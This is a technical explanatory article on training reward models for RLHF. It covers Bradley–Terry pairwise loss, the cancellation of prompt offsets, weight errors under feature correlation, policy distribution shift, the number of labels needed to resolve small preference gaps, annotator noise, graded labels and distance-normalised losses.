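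They tested the layer on 57 Atari games with five seeds each, setting k to the number of actions. It reached DQN's best overall score in less than 40% of the training time. The relative gap, meaning the gap divided by the size of the average action value, increased in a large majority of games.

This doesn't show that larger gaps caused the higher scores. The layer reduced overestimation in every game, and smaller values raise the relative gap even when the absolute gap stays the same. Nagarajan and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for either effect.

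Nagarajan and colleagues also found that the dueling network did not outperform DQN overall, which weakens the evidence for it. They suggest that newer training settings may have improved DQN enough to remove the advantage that Wang and colleagues found.

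## Which parts of the problem does pairwise training remove from reward models?

Almost any language model can answer some prompts well, but most fail on others, so the average reward of the responses varies from prompt to prompt, just as value varies from state to state in reinforcement learning. A network that predicted rewards directly would have to learn these averages as well as the differences between responses. Pairwise training removes the need to learn the averages, because it compares responses to the same prompt.

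### Why the common term drops out

Take any reward function r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response, and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two responses to one prompt, the added amount cancels:

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The Bradley–Terry model computes the probability of a preference from this difference alone. So each label has the same probability under r and r′, and each pair has the same loss, which Zhao states as a formal proposition. A network could add 100 to the reward for every answer about politics and subtract 40 from the reward for every poem without changing its total loss.

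Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that the shift also preserves the ranking of the responses to each prompt and every best-of-n choice. They contrast this with training on ratings, where the network learns to match a number that an annotator gave to each response. Let e be the score minus the rating. For the responses to one prompt,

average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e.

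The first term on the right penalises errors in the average for the prompt, and the second penalises errors in the differences between the responses. The Bradley–Terry loss has no equivalent of the first term.

Pairwise training removes the common term without having to estimate it, whereas a baseline subtracts an estimate. The coarse approximator in the earlier example favoured the wrong action because the common term changed between states. If it learned from comparisons of the two actions in each state, it could give the better action 1 and the worse action −1 in every state, which fits the true gap of 2 exactly.

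How much pairwise training helps depends on the size of the common term it removes. In the Atari game Seaquest, the average state value was several hundred times the average action gap. Helpfulness ratings of responses in the HelpSteer dataset run only from 0 to 4, so the common term can't be hundreds of times larger than a typical gap.

Removing the common term had mixed results in an experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer, some on both terms of the equation and others on the variance term alone. The larger models ranked 76.1% of test pairs correctly without the common term and 75.3% with it. When trained on pairs from a later dataset, HelpSteer2, the models ranked 65.0% correctly without it and 68.1% with it. The ratings in HelpSteer2 vary very little between prompts, so there was almost no common term to remove. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski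 had also chosen the training settings for the models that used both terms, which may have put the variance-only models at a disadvantage. Pairwise training removes the common term, but this may help reward models much less than it helped in control problems with short time steps.

### Scores for different prompts

Because c(x) can be anything, the loss doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, the first isn't necessarily better. A developer who wants to discard every answer below some absolute standard therefore has to fix the zero point of the scores separately, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes.

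Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested such thresholds on six widely used reward models. For five of the six, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their HelpSteer data kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. They also found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. Three of the six models were trained on preferences and three on ratings, so pairwise training can't be the only source of the offsets.

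Scores may differ across prompts by more than a constant for each prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences. The relation between a response's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt.

The offsets still carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, and then selected the top 30% of all responses in HelpSteer. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although the ranking within each prompt didn't change. One plausible explanation is that the features that distinguish good answers to one prompt, such as whether they address the question, also vary between prompts. A network that learns to reward these features within prompts will then also reward them across prompts to some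 extent. But the pairwise loss doesn't enforce this transfer, so a developer who relies on it has to check it against ratings.

### The network still scores each response alone

The usual reward model scores each response separately, though some models process both together. The Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one score from the other only after this scoring, so the subtraction doesn't remove errors specific to one response, such as an undeserved bonus for length.

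A linear reward model shows where such errors come from. Its reward is w·φ, where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response, and w is a list of weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses reward models of this form, with features taken from a language model without its last layer. The paper holds the features fixed to simplify the theory, although real training usually changes them along with the weights.

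Let w be the true weights and ŵ the learned ones. For two responses with features φ1 and φ2,

true gap = w·(φ1 − φ2)

predicted margin = ŵ·(φ1 − φ2)

error in the margin = (ŵ − w)·(φ1 − φ2).

The error depends on how much the responses differ in their features, not directly on how much they differ in reward, so two pairs with the same small reward gap can have very different errors.

In this example, responses have two features, style and correctness, with true weights of 0.2 and 1.0. The reward model has learned weights of 0.5 and 0.9, so it overrates style and slightly underrates correctness. The table gives the differences between a better response and a worse one.

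| Better response | Style difference | Correctness difference | True gap | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally polished, slightly more correct | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Plainer, more correct | −1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.23 |
| Plainer, much more correct | −1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Two answers to a tax question might be almost identical except that one gets a minor detail wrong. The model ranks them correctly because they barely differ in style, so the error in its style weight has almost no effect. If one answer explains the rule correctly in clumsy prose and the other is elegant but partly wrong, the model scores the elegant one higher. The true gap is 0.1 in both cases, but the error in the predicted gap is only −0.01 in the first and −0.33 in the second.

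When two responses have the same style, these weights never reverse their ranking, however small the true gap. When the better response is one unit plainer, they reverse the ranking for any true gap up to about 0.36, but if it is 0.1 units plainer, they do so only for gaps up to about 0.036. Responses with similar features therefore behave like the earlier options with highly correlated errors.

The formula assumes that the features capture everything that affects the true reward. A network might give nearly the same features to two calculations that differ in a single digit. The predicted margin would then be close to zero, even if an error in that digit made one of the calculations useless. Similar features limit the error caused by wrong weights, but not the error caused by information missing from the features.

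### What the labelled pairs can't correct

More labels don't always fix the weights. Suppose that in every labelled pair, the more polished response is also more correct, and that the difference in correctness is exactly three times the difference in style. For differences of 0.1 in style and 0.3 in correctness, the two sets of weights give

true weights: 0.2 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.32

learned weights: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32.

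They agree on every pair of this kind, so they have the same loss no matter how many labels there are. However, they disagree about the plain but more correct answer in the table.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) treats a free prompt offset in the same algebraic terms. Any change to the weights that leaves all the differences between paired responses unchanged lies in the null space of a matrix built from their features, and it can't be detected from the labels. An offset is harmless because it doesn't affect any choice within a prompt, but changing the weights from (0.2, 1.0) to (0.5, 0.9) is harmful when the model compares responses in which style and correctness conflict.

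Real data are less extreme but can have similar patterns. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of preference pairs. The model learned to exploit surface cues. In that collection, the cues predict which response the annotators preferred, so using them lowers the training loss.

Zhao warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach a reward model about format or when to refuse, but little about subtle truthfulness. But when the two responses are very similar, the labels are noisier and cost more.

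Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear model that has the same limitation. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there are n labelled pairs and d features, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

root-mean-square error in the margin ≤ C × √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n],

where C is a constant and the average runs over the labelled pairs. Four times as many labels therefore halve the bound when everything else stays the same. But the bound covers only the average error on the labelled pairs. In the example with fixed proportions that error is already zero, and the model still prefers the elegant wrong answer.

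They also show that this can lead to poor choices. For any number of labels above one, there is a problem in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average. Under the same assumptions, the loss from a pessimistic method, which marks down responses that the data represent poorly, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. These problems were specially constructed, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary reward models fail this way.

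*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* explains that if the sampled pairs hardly differ in some direction, their labels contain very little information about the corresponding weights, and the theoretical guarantees become weak. This can happen even though a language model gives every possible response some probability. In the running example, a plain correct answer and an elegant wrong one may both be possible, but if they almost never appear together in a labelled pair, the style weight will remain uncertain.

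### Labels from one policy, choices for another

Developers often collect comparisons of responses from the policy that exists before reinforcement learning, or from other models altogether. They then use the reward model to train a policy whose responses gradually become different. (Best-of-n sampling from the original policy has less of this mismatch, because its candidates come from the same distribution as the labelled responses. However, the final choice is between the highest-scoring candidates, which may not be typical.)

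Training a policy on the learned reward can produce the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. Under the learned weights, one more unit of style is worth 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, units of correctness, compared with only 0.2 under the true weights. The policy can therefore increase its reward by improving style at the expense of correctness, even if the two went together in the labelled pairs.

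Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse this shift in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starting from the fact that training finds the best fit to pairs from the initial policy. If the network can't represent the true reward exactly, the best fit to pairs from a later policy will generally be different. Even unlimited labels on pairs from the initial policy won't remove that difference.

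Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the initial policy writes between 100 and 300 words, the model will learn from the labels that longer is better. If a later policy writes between 400 and 600 words, the model will wrongly rank every pair of its answers that differ in length. A more flexible network could fit the true relationship, but the labels would still contain no evidence about answers above 300 words.

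Ackermann and colleagues first demonstrate the effect on a small artificial task with two-dimensional actions and a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs from the initial policy accurately. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy quickly fell, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

The remedy reuses the old labels. It weights each pair by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the initial one, so pairs that have become more likely count for more. It then retrains the reward model on the weighted pairs. In the artificial task, three rounds of reweighting and retraining brought the policy close to the best possible one.

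They also tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, using a larger reward model both in place of human annotators and to judge the results. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter language model beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary training and 73.6% after three rounds of the corrected method, averaged over three random seeds.

Much of this improvement may have another cause. After each round, the method also changes the policy from which it measures the Kullback–Leibler penalty, so the language model can move further from its starting point. Separate runs with one seed each tested this change by itself:

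| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| New reference policy for the penalty, old reward model | 67.5% |
| New reference policy and reweighted reward model, two rounds | 68.6% |
| New reference policy and reweighted reward model, three rounds | 71.7% |

The new reference policy alone produced about two thirds of the total gain. This suggests the old reward model was still useful on responses further from the initial policy than the ordinary penalty allows.

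The reweighting was also very mild. The ratio of two probabilities for a long text can be enormous, so in the language-model experiments Ackermann and colleagues raised the ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into a weight of about 1.1. The theory predicts a benefit from the full ratios, and it isn't clear how much of that benefit remains with such a small exponent. The results on summaries are therefore weaker evidence of serious harm from the shift of pairs than the overall win rates suggest.

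Other work has tried to keep the reward model up to date. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to the policy's new responses after each round of training, without new labels. This sped up training on a task where the language model had to decide whether to comply with or refuse a request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had to keep retraining a network that scores written critiques, because it became inaccurate as the critiques changed. They trained the network by regression on numerical targets, so the problem isn't limited to pairwise training.

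*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical result for any method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. The method's worst-case error depends on how well the policy that generated the responses covers the responses the best policy would give. If a different language model generated the responses, the error depends on that model's coverage.

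Moving from one preference dataset to another changes more than the pairs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models could get worse on other datasets even within a single category such as harmlessness. The datasets differed in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the instructions to annotators, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new pairs from the effect of new standards.

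There is also evidence that a fixed reward can remain accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four language models, froze it and used it to train a fifth. Over 25,600 answers in each run, the reward's probabilities continued to track how often the new model's answers were correct. The average reward never rose above the true accuracy, so the model didn't appear to be exploiting errors in the reward. But the questions had an answer key, and the reward estimated the probability that an answer was correct. A score for the quality of an essay or advice may be harder to keep accurate.

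A shift of pairs probably reduces ranking accuracy most for pairs that are close in value. This follows from the linear model if the size of the error is unrelated to the gap. An error of −0.33 reverses the order of a pair with a gap of 0.1 but not of a pair with a gap of 0.8. Ackermann and colleagues measured accuracy over all pairs together, so their results don't test this prediction. Training could also have the opposite effect if it makes the policy's responses more alike, since smaller differences in features mean smaller errors.

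The direct solution is to ask people to compare responses from the current policy, but Ackermann and colleagues avoided this because of the cost and time. It could be expensive for the plain answer and the elegant one because, under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time if the true gap were 0.1.

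## How many comparisons does it take to detect a small difference?

If each annotator has a 52.5% chance of preferring the better answer, a vote among 100 of them will still favour the worse one about three times in ten. The Bradley–Terry model gives the number of votes needed to identify the better answer reliably.

### The cost of ordering one pair

Suppose that n annotators independently label the same pair, and that each prefers the better response with probability p. The share who choose it averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The majority is right when this share is above one half. For that to happen 95% of the time, p has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above one half, so

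n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

For small gaps, p − ½ is about a quarter of the gap and p(1 − p) is about ¼, which gives

n ≈ 10.8 / gap².

| Reward gap | Share preferring the better response | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 108,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 42 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 10 |

Requiring 99% reliability instead of 95% doubles each number. Even a cleverer analysis of the votes would need many labels. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that any method needs at least 324 labels to tell a gap of 0.1 from a gap of −0.1 with 95% reliability, and this minimum also grows as 1/gap². Since a mistake on the pair loses only 0.1 in value, collecting 1,080 labels to prevent one on a single prompt would rarely be worthwhile.

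### Size and order

Labels from a close pair are poor at revealing which response is better, but they are the best kind for estimating the size of the gap. When the gap changes slightly, p changes by p(1 − p) times as much, and the variance of a single label is also p(1 − p). The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can pin down a quantity, is the square of the first divided by the second:

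information per label = p(1 − p).

This is largest, at ¼, when the gap is zero. The typical error in a gap estimated from n labels is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), so 100 labels give:

| True gap | Information per label | Typical error in the estimated gap | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.23 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.007 | about 1.2 | over 99.9% |

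When the gap is 5, there is about a 50% chance that all 100 annotators agree, and if they do, their labels can't distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 50. The labels show that a gap of 0.1 is small, but not which option is better.

The size of a difference affects how evenly the labels split, so estimating it takes several labels of the same pair or of related pairs. Xing measured how much information a single choice carries, using data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference.

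### Learning from one label per pair

Reward models often learn from datasets with a single label per pair. When the gap is 0.1, that label is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Training can still work because the model estimates weights that apply to every pair, rather than estimating each gap separately.

In the earlier example, the true reward gave style a weight of 0.2 and correctness a weight of 1.0. Suppose that the labelled pairs vary independently in both features, with differences of +1 or −1, and that each pair gets one label. The large-sample formula for logistic regression then gives the approximate number of labels needed to rank two new pairs correctly with 95% probability:

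| Better response | Style difference | Correctness difference | True gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally polished, slightly more correct | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14 |
| Plainer, more correct | −1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1,440 |

The model can rank the first pair once it learns that correctness is good, which it learns quickly from pairs with large differences in correctness. Ranking the second pair requires learning that 0.3 units of correctness outweigh one unit of style. That takes more labels than a direct vote on the pair would, but the same 1,440 labels can also help rank every other pair, on any prompt.

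Pairs with close rewards can be valuable training data for this purpose. If one answer is a unit plainer and 0.2 units more correct than another, and their rewards are equal, votes will split evenly. The model can learn from that split that the style weight is a fifth of the correctness weight. Two nearly identical answers also split the vote evenly, but the model learns almost nothing from them because their features hardly differ.

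The error bound from Zhu and colleagues, which halves when the number of labels quadruples, also depends on the information per label. The full version divides the earlier expression by γ, the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. It assumes a linear reward with fixed features, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and bounded features and weights, which limit how large a reward gap can be. If the largest possible gap rises from 1 to 5, γ falls from 0.197 to 0.007, and keeping the same bound takes almost 900 times as many labels. Training would rarely need that many, because the bound treats every pair as if it had the largest gap. When developers can choose which pairs to label, Zhu and colleagues recommend those whose feature differences are poorly covered by earlier pairs.

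A small average error doesn't guarantee the right order, though. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the fact that an error smaller than the gap can't reverse a pair. The share of pairs with an error above k is at most the mean squared error divided by k², so for any k,

ranking accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − (mean squared error in the margin) / k².

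If the mean squared error is 0.01 and 90% of pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, the model ranks at least 86% of pairs correctly. If the minimum gap k is 0.1 instead, the last term of the formula is 1, so the formula gives no guarantee of accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the mean squared error depends on the number of labels, the flexibility of the model and the "connectivity" of the labelled pairs, which measures how well those pairs constrain the comparisons the model will later make. In a simulation with 16 items, changing which pairs they sampled to improve connectivity raised accuracy when the gaps between items were large, but not when they were very small.

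They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, ranked 74.0% of the pairs correctly. SHP, a dataset from Reddit, had smaller predicted margins than HH-RLHF but more than four times the connectivity, and the model trained on it reached 78.4%. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences, such as subject matter.

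More labels often bring only modest gains. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite an estimate that doubling a dataset of summaries raised accuracy by 1.1%. In their experiments, doubling the best of four datasets raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 2.4% to 4.7%. On a broader test, more data sometimes made the models worse, and 10,000 examples from one dataset could beat 140,000 from another, results that random label noise alone wouldn't explain.

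### How often annotators agree

Two annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that each prefers the higher-value response. The agreement rate is 50.1% for a gap of 0.1, 61% for a gap of 1 and 79% for a gap of 2.

Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites rates of only 60% to 70% at OpenAI and Anthropic. If every pair had the same gap, 73% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.65, but these averages mix obvious choices with close ones.

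To look at close pairs separately, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and used the models' average predicted margin to estimate how strong each preference was. They sorted the validation pairs by margin into groups of 500 and compared the human labels with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, but only 54.4% in the group with margins closest to zero. GPT-4 is an imperfect stand-in for people, and it may share some of the reward models' biases.

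People also sometimes change their preferences when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). With so few cases, the true rate could be close to chance.

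Agreement also varies by task. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found 56% agreement about which of two arguments was more persuasive, and people were more consistent when the gap between the arguments was large. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar corrections, four people reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs where three AI judges were unanimous and on 38% of those where the judges split. AI judges and people therefore seem to find some of the same pairs difficult.

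*Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites research in which disagreement on subjective tasks was reproducible and reflected real differences in interpretation rather than error. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, collecting more labels will measure that split more precisely. The Bradley–Terry model turns the split into a gap of 0.4, which looks the same as a small difference in quality that everyone would recognise on reflection.

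### Random mistakes

Suppose annotators accidentally reverse their choices with probability q, regardless of the responses. This multiplies the preference's excess over one half, p − ½, by 1 − 2q. With q = 0.3, a preference of 73.1% becomes 59.2%. Most labels still favor the better response, but detecting a small gap takes about six times as many labels as it would without these errors.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by flipping 30% of the labels in four datasets and training four language models of different sizes on each. The resulting reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected from the calculation, but most rankings didn't reverse.

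These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of that accuracy if it guessed at random. Shen and colleagues also measured accuracy over all pairs, so their results don't show how many of the close ones were reversed. Random flips are also a mild kind of error, since they favour neither response.

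### Differences that annotators miss

Xing studies annotators who don't notice everything that matters. In this model,

log-odds of choosing the first response = η + β × (true gap).

The multiplier β measures how much of the true difference the annotator detects. The default η covers influences such as a preference for familiar formats or for the response that comes first. The Bradley–Terry model is the case where β = 1 and η = 0.

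Suppose a medical answer has a dangerous dosage error in a long table. The true gap between it and a correct answer is 2, but few annotators check the table, so β = 0.05. With no default, the log-odds are 0.1, and 52.5% of annotators choose the correct answer, just as they would if the gap were 0.1 and they had noticed everything. No one can tell the two cases apart from the labels alone, and a reward model fitted to this pair would learn a gap of 0.1 in both.

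The information per label is now β² × p(1 − p). For the true gap of 2, it falls from 0.105 at β = 1 to about 0.0006 at β = 0.05, a factor of about 170. If β = 0 and there is no default, the labels are fair coin tosses and contain no information about the gap. An even split is therefore a sign of an informative pair only if the annotators were paying attention.

If β is the same for every pair, the reward model's scores are only compressed, and their order stays correct. When β varies, the order can be wrong even with unlimited labels. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. At one of the scales that Xing considers, the preferences are:

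| Comparison | True gap | Share preferring the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

The majority is right every time. But if the three comparisons are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0, so it ranks B first. No set of scores can match all three percentages, and the strong preference for B over C pushes B's score above A's.

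A consistent default can reverse a ranking without leaving such a contradiction in the data. In the example with style and correctness, suppose β = 0.2 for every pair and annotators give each unit of style an undeserved bonus of 0.16. The log-odds for the plainer, more correct answer are then 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.14, so only 46.5% of annotators choose it. A reward model can fit these preferences perfectly, and more labels would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order.

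Xing looked for contradictions like the one among A, B and C in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The models' win rates fit a single set of scores less well than chance would explain (p = 0.008). However, the mismatch was tiny, roughly 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for noise, and counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes also combine many users and prompts, which can create contradictions even if everyone pays full attention. The result is therefore weak evidence that inattention reverses rankings in practice.

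The experiment with tilted bars gives clearer evidence that sensitivity varies. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive one. For small differences, the least sensitive participant would therefore have to give about 36 times as many labels to reach the same reliability.

### Ties and graded labels

Annotators can give more information than which of two responses they prefer. In Chatbot Arena, 31% of votes were ties, which a standard Bradley–Terry fit has to discard or convert.

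Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, keep ties by giving each label a number z. If the first response is better, z = 1, if the two are the same, z = 0.5, and if the second is better, z = 0. The loss is

−z × log σ(predicted margin) − (1 − z) × log σ(−predicted margin).

For a tie, this loss is lowest when the margin is zero. A five-level scale adds values for "slightly better" and "slightly worse". The method assumes that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

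They tested the method with simulated labels. A large reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair, and they converted it into labels with two, three or five levels. The table shows how accurately two small reward models trained on those labels ranked the pairs in RewardBench, a public test, averaged over five runs:

| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
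|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs from the training collection, three or five levels improved accuracy by less than half a point.

The simulation probably overstates how well graded labels from people would work. For a pair with a 52.5% preference, the simulated three-level label is "same" 95% of the time and "better" 5% of the time. The simulation never labels the worse response "better", so one "better" label is enough to identify the better response, and 59 labels give a 95% chance of seeing one. Real annotators are often wrong or change their minds when they call a response slightly better.

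Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs fixed. With 25% ties, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma and barely changed for Llama. Larger shares gave mixed results. When every pair was a tie, both models did worse than chance, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly. A model can learn from ties how much correctness offsets a unit of style, but it needs some pairs with a preferred response to learn that correctness is good.

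An older alternative adds a separate probability of a tie to the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues object that this requires tuning an extra threshold, and that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties.

Another option is to collect rankings of several responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can learn from those pairs separately, though fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently in large samples.

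*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the model's output instead of the labels. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Training increases the probability that the preferred response has the higher rating, and the final score is the average rating. The paper reports a gain of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but some of that comes from a different base model. With the same base model, switching from the Bradley–Terry loss to the new one improved accuracy by only 1.1% to 2.1%.

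Averaging the ratings was essential for separating similar responses. When the model used only the most likely rating, accuracy fell by between 8.7% and 17.5%, mainly because many pairs ended in ties.

Adding a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" to each response helped on questions with verifiable answers but lowered RewardBench accuracy at all four model sizes. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the labels, which came mostly from an AI system. On a role-playing task with more careful human labels, the same method raised the overall score from 64.3% to 65.4%, and from 68.1% to 70.2% when the training data also included general preferences.

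Response times could add information without extra work for annotators. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, hundreds of times as much as the choice itself. Xing suggests that annotation platforms release response times, but it isn't yet clear how well the result carries over from judging angles to judging long answers.

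## How does the training loss treat close pairs?

A label affects a reward model only by updating its parameters, and the Bradley–Terry loss makes some updates much larger than others. If the network represents two responses almost identically, their label causes only a small update, even when the model ranks them in the wrong order.

### The size of an update

Before it scores a response, the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers h, called the representation. The final layer, or scoring head, multiplies these numbers by weights w and adds a constant b:

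score = w·h + b.

The constant cancels when the model compares two responses, so the predicted margin is

m = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected).

The loss is −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the derivative of m with respect to w is h_chosen − h_rejected. Gradient descent multiplies the two and moves against the result:

change in w = learning rate × σ(−m) × (h_chosen − h_rejected).

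The factor σ(−m) is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. It is close to 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair wrongly, ½ when the scores are equal, and close to 0 when the chosen response scores much higher. The difference between the representations doesn't depend on whether the ranking is right.

In the earlier example, the true weights for style and correctness were 0.2 and 1.0, and the model had learned 0.5 and 0.9. The table compares two pairs under the learned weights. The last column is the size of the update before multiplying by the learning rate.

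| Chosen response | Style difference | Correctness difference | Predicted margin | σ(−m) | Distance | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly plainer, slightly more correct | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| More polished, much more correct | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 2.24 | 0.20 |

The model ranks the similar pair wrongly and the distant pair correctly, but the distant pair's update is two and a half times as large as the similar pair's. The similar pair lowers the style weight by 0.076, but the distant pair raises it by 0.091, so together they increase a weight that is already too high.

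### Measurements in real networks

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, extend this calculation to the layers below the scoring head. They assume that if two responses have similar representations, a small change to those layers moves both representations in nearly the same way. The whole update is then at most

σ(−m) × k × (distance between the representations),

where k depends on the network. Under this assumption, similar representations guarantee a small update, but distant ones don't guarantee a large one.

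Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal predicted margins and found that, within each group, the gradient grew with the distance. The correlation between the distance and the full gradient of the margin, including all the lower layers, was 0.93 for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

In RewardBench, pairs in the reasoning category had the most similar representations and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs are two versions of the same program. In one pair, a function should return the largest prime factor of n by trying each candidate j. The correct version checks whether j is prime, but the faulty version checks n, a difference of one letter. A safety pair, by contrast, may contain a refusal and a full answer to a harmful request.

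The two programs are far apart in value, since one works and the other doesn't, but the letter that makes the difference barely changes the network's representation. Xie and colleagues distinguish such pairs from near-duplicates with no meaningful difference and point out that the Bradley–Terry loss gives both kinds small updates.

### Dividing by the distance

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

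weight = μ / (distance between the representations),

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. A pair at half the average distance counts double. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't reduce its loss simply by moving the representations apart. With μ = 1.2, the updates in the table above become 0.61 for the similar pair and 0.11 for the distant one.

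Xie and colleagues trained the two language models as reward models on 80,000 pairs from each of two collections, Skywork-Reward-Preference and Unified-Feedback, which combines several public datasets. The table shows how NormBT changed accuracy on RewardBench, in percentage points:

| Model and training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
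| Llama, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 |

The gains are largest in the category with the smallest distances between representations, as the explanation predicts. For Gemma, Xie and colleagues also looked at the pairs that the model ranked correctly with only one of the two losses, and found that NormBT's advantage was greatest where the representations were most similar. The Chat-Hard score barely changed, but the pairs in that category are further apart in representation, so they are probably hard for another reason.

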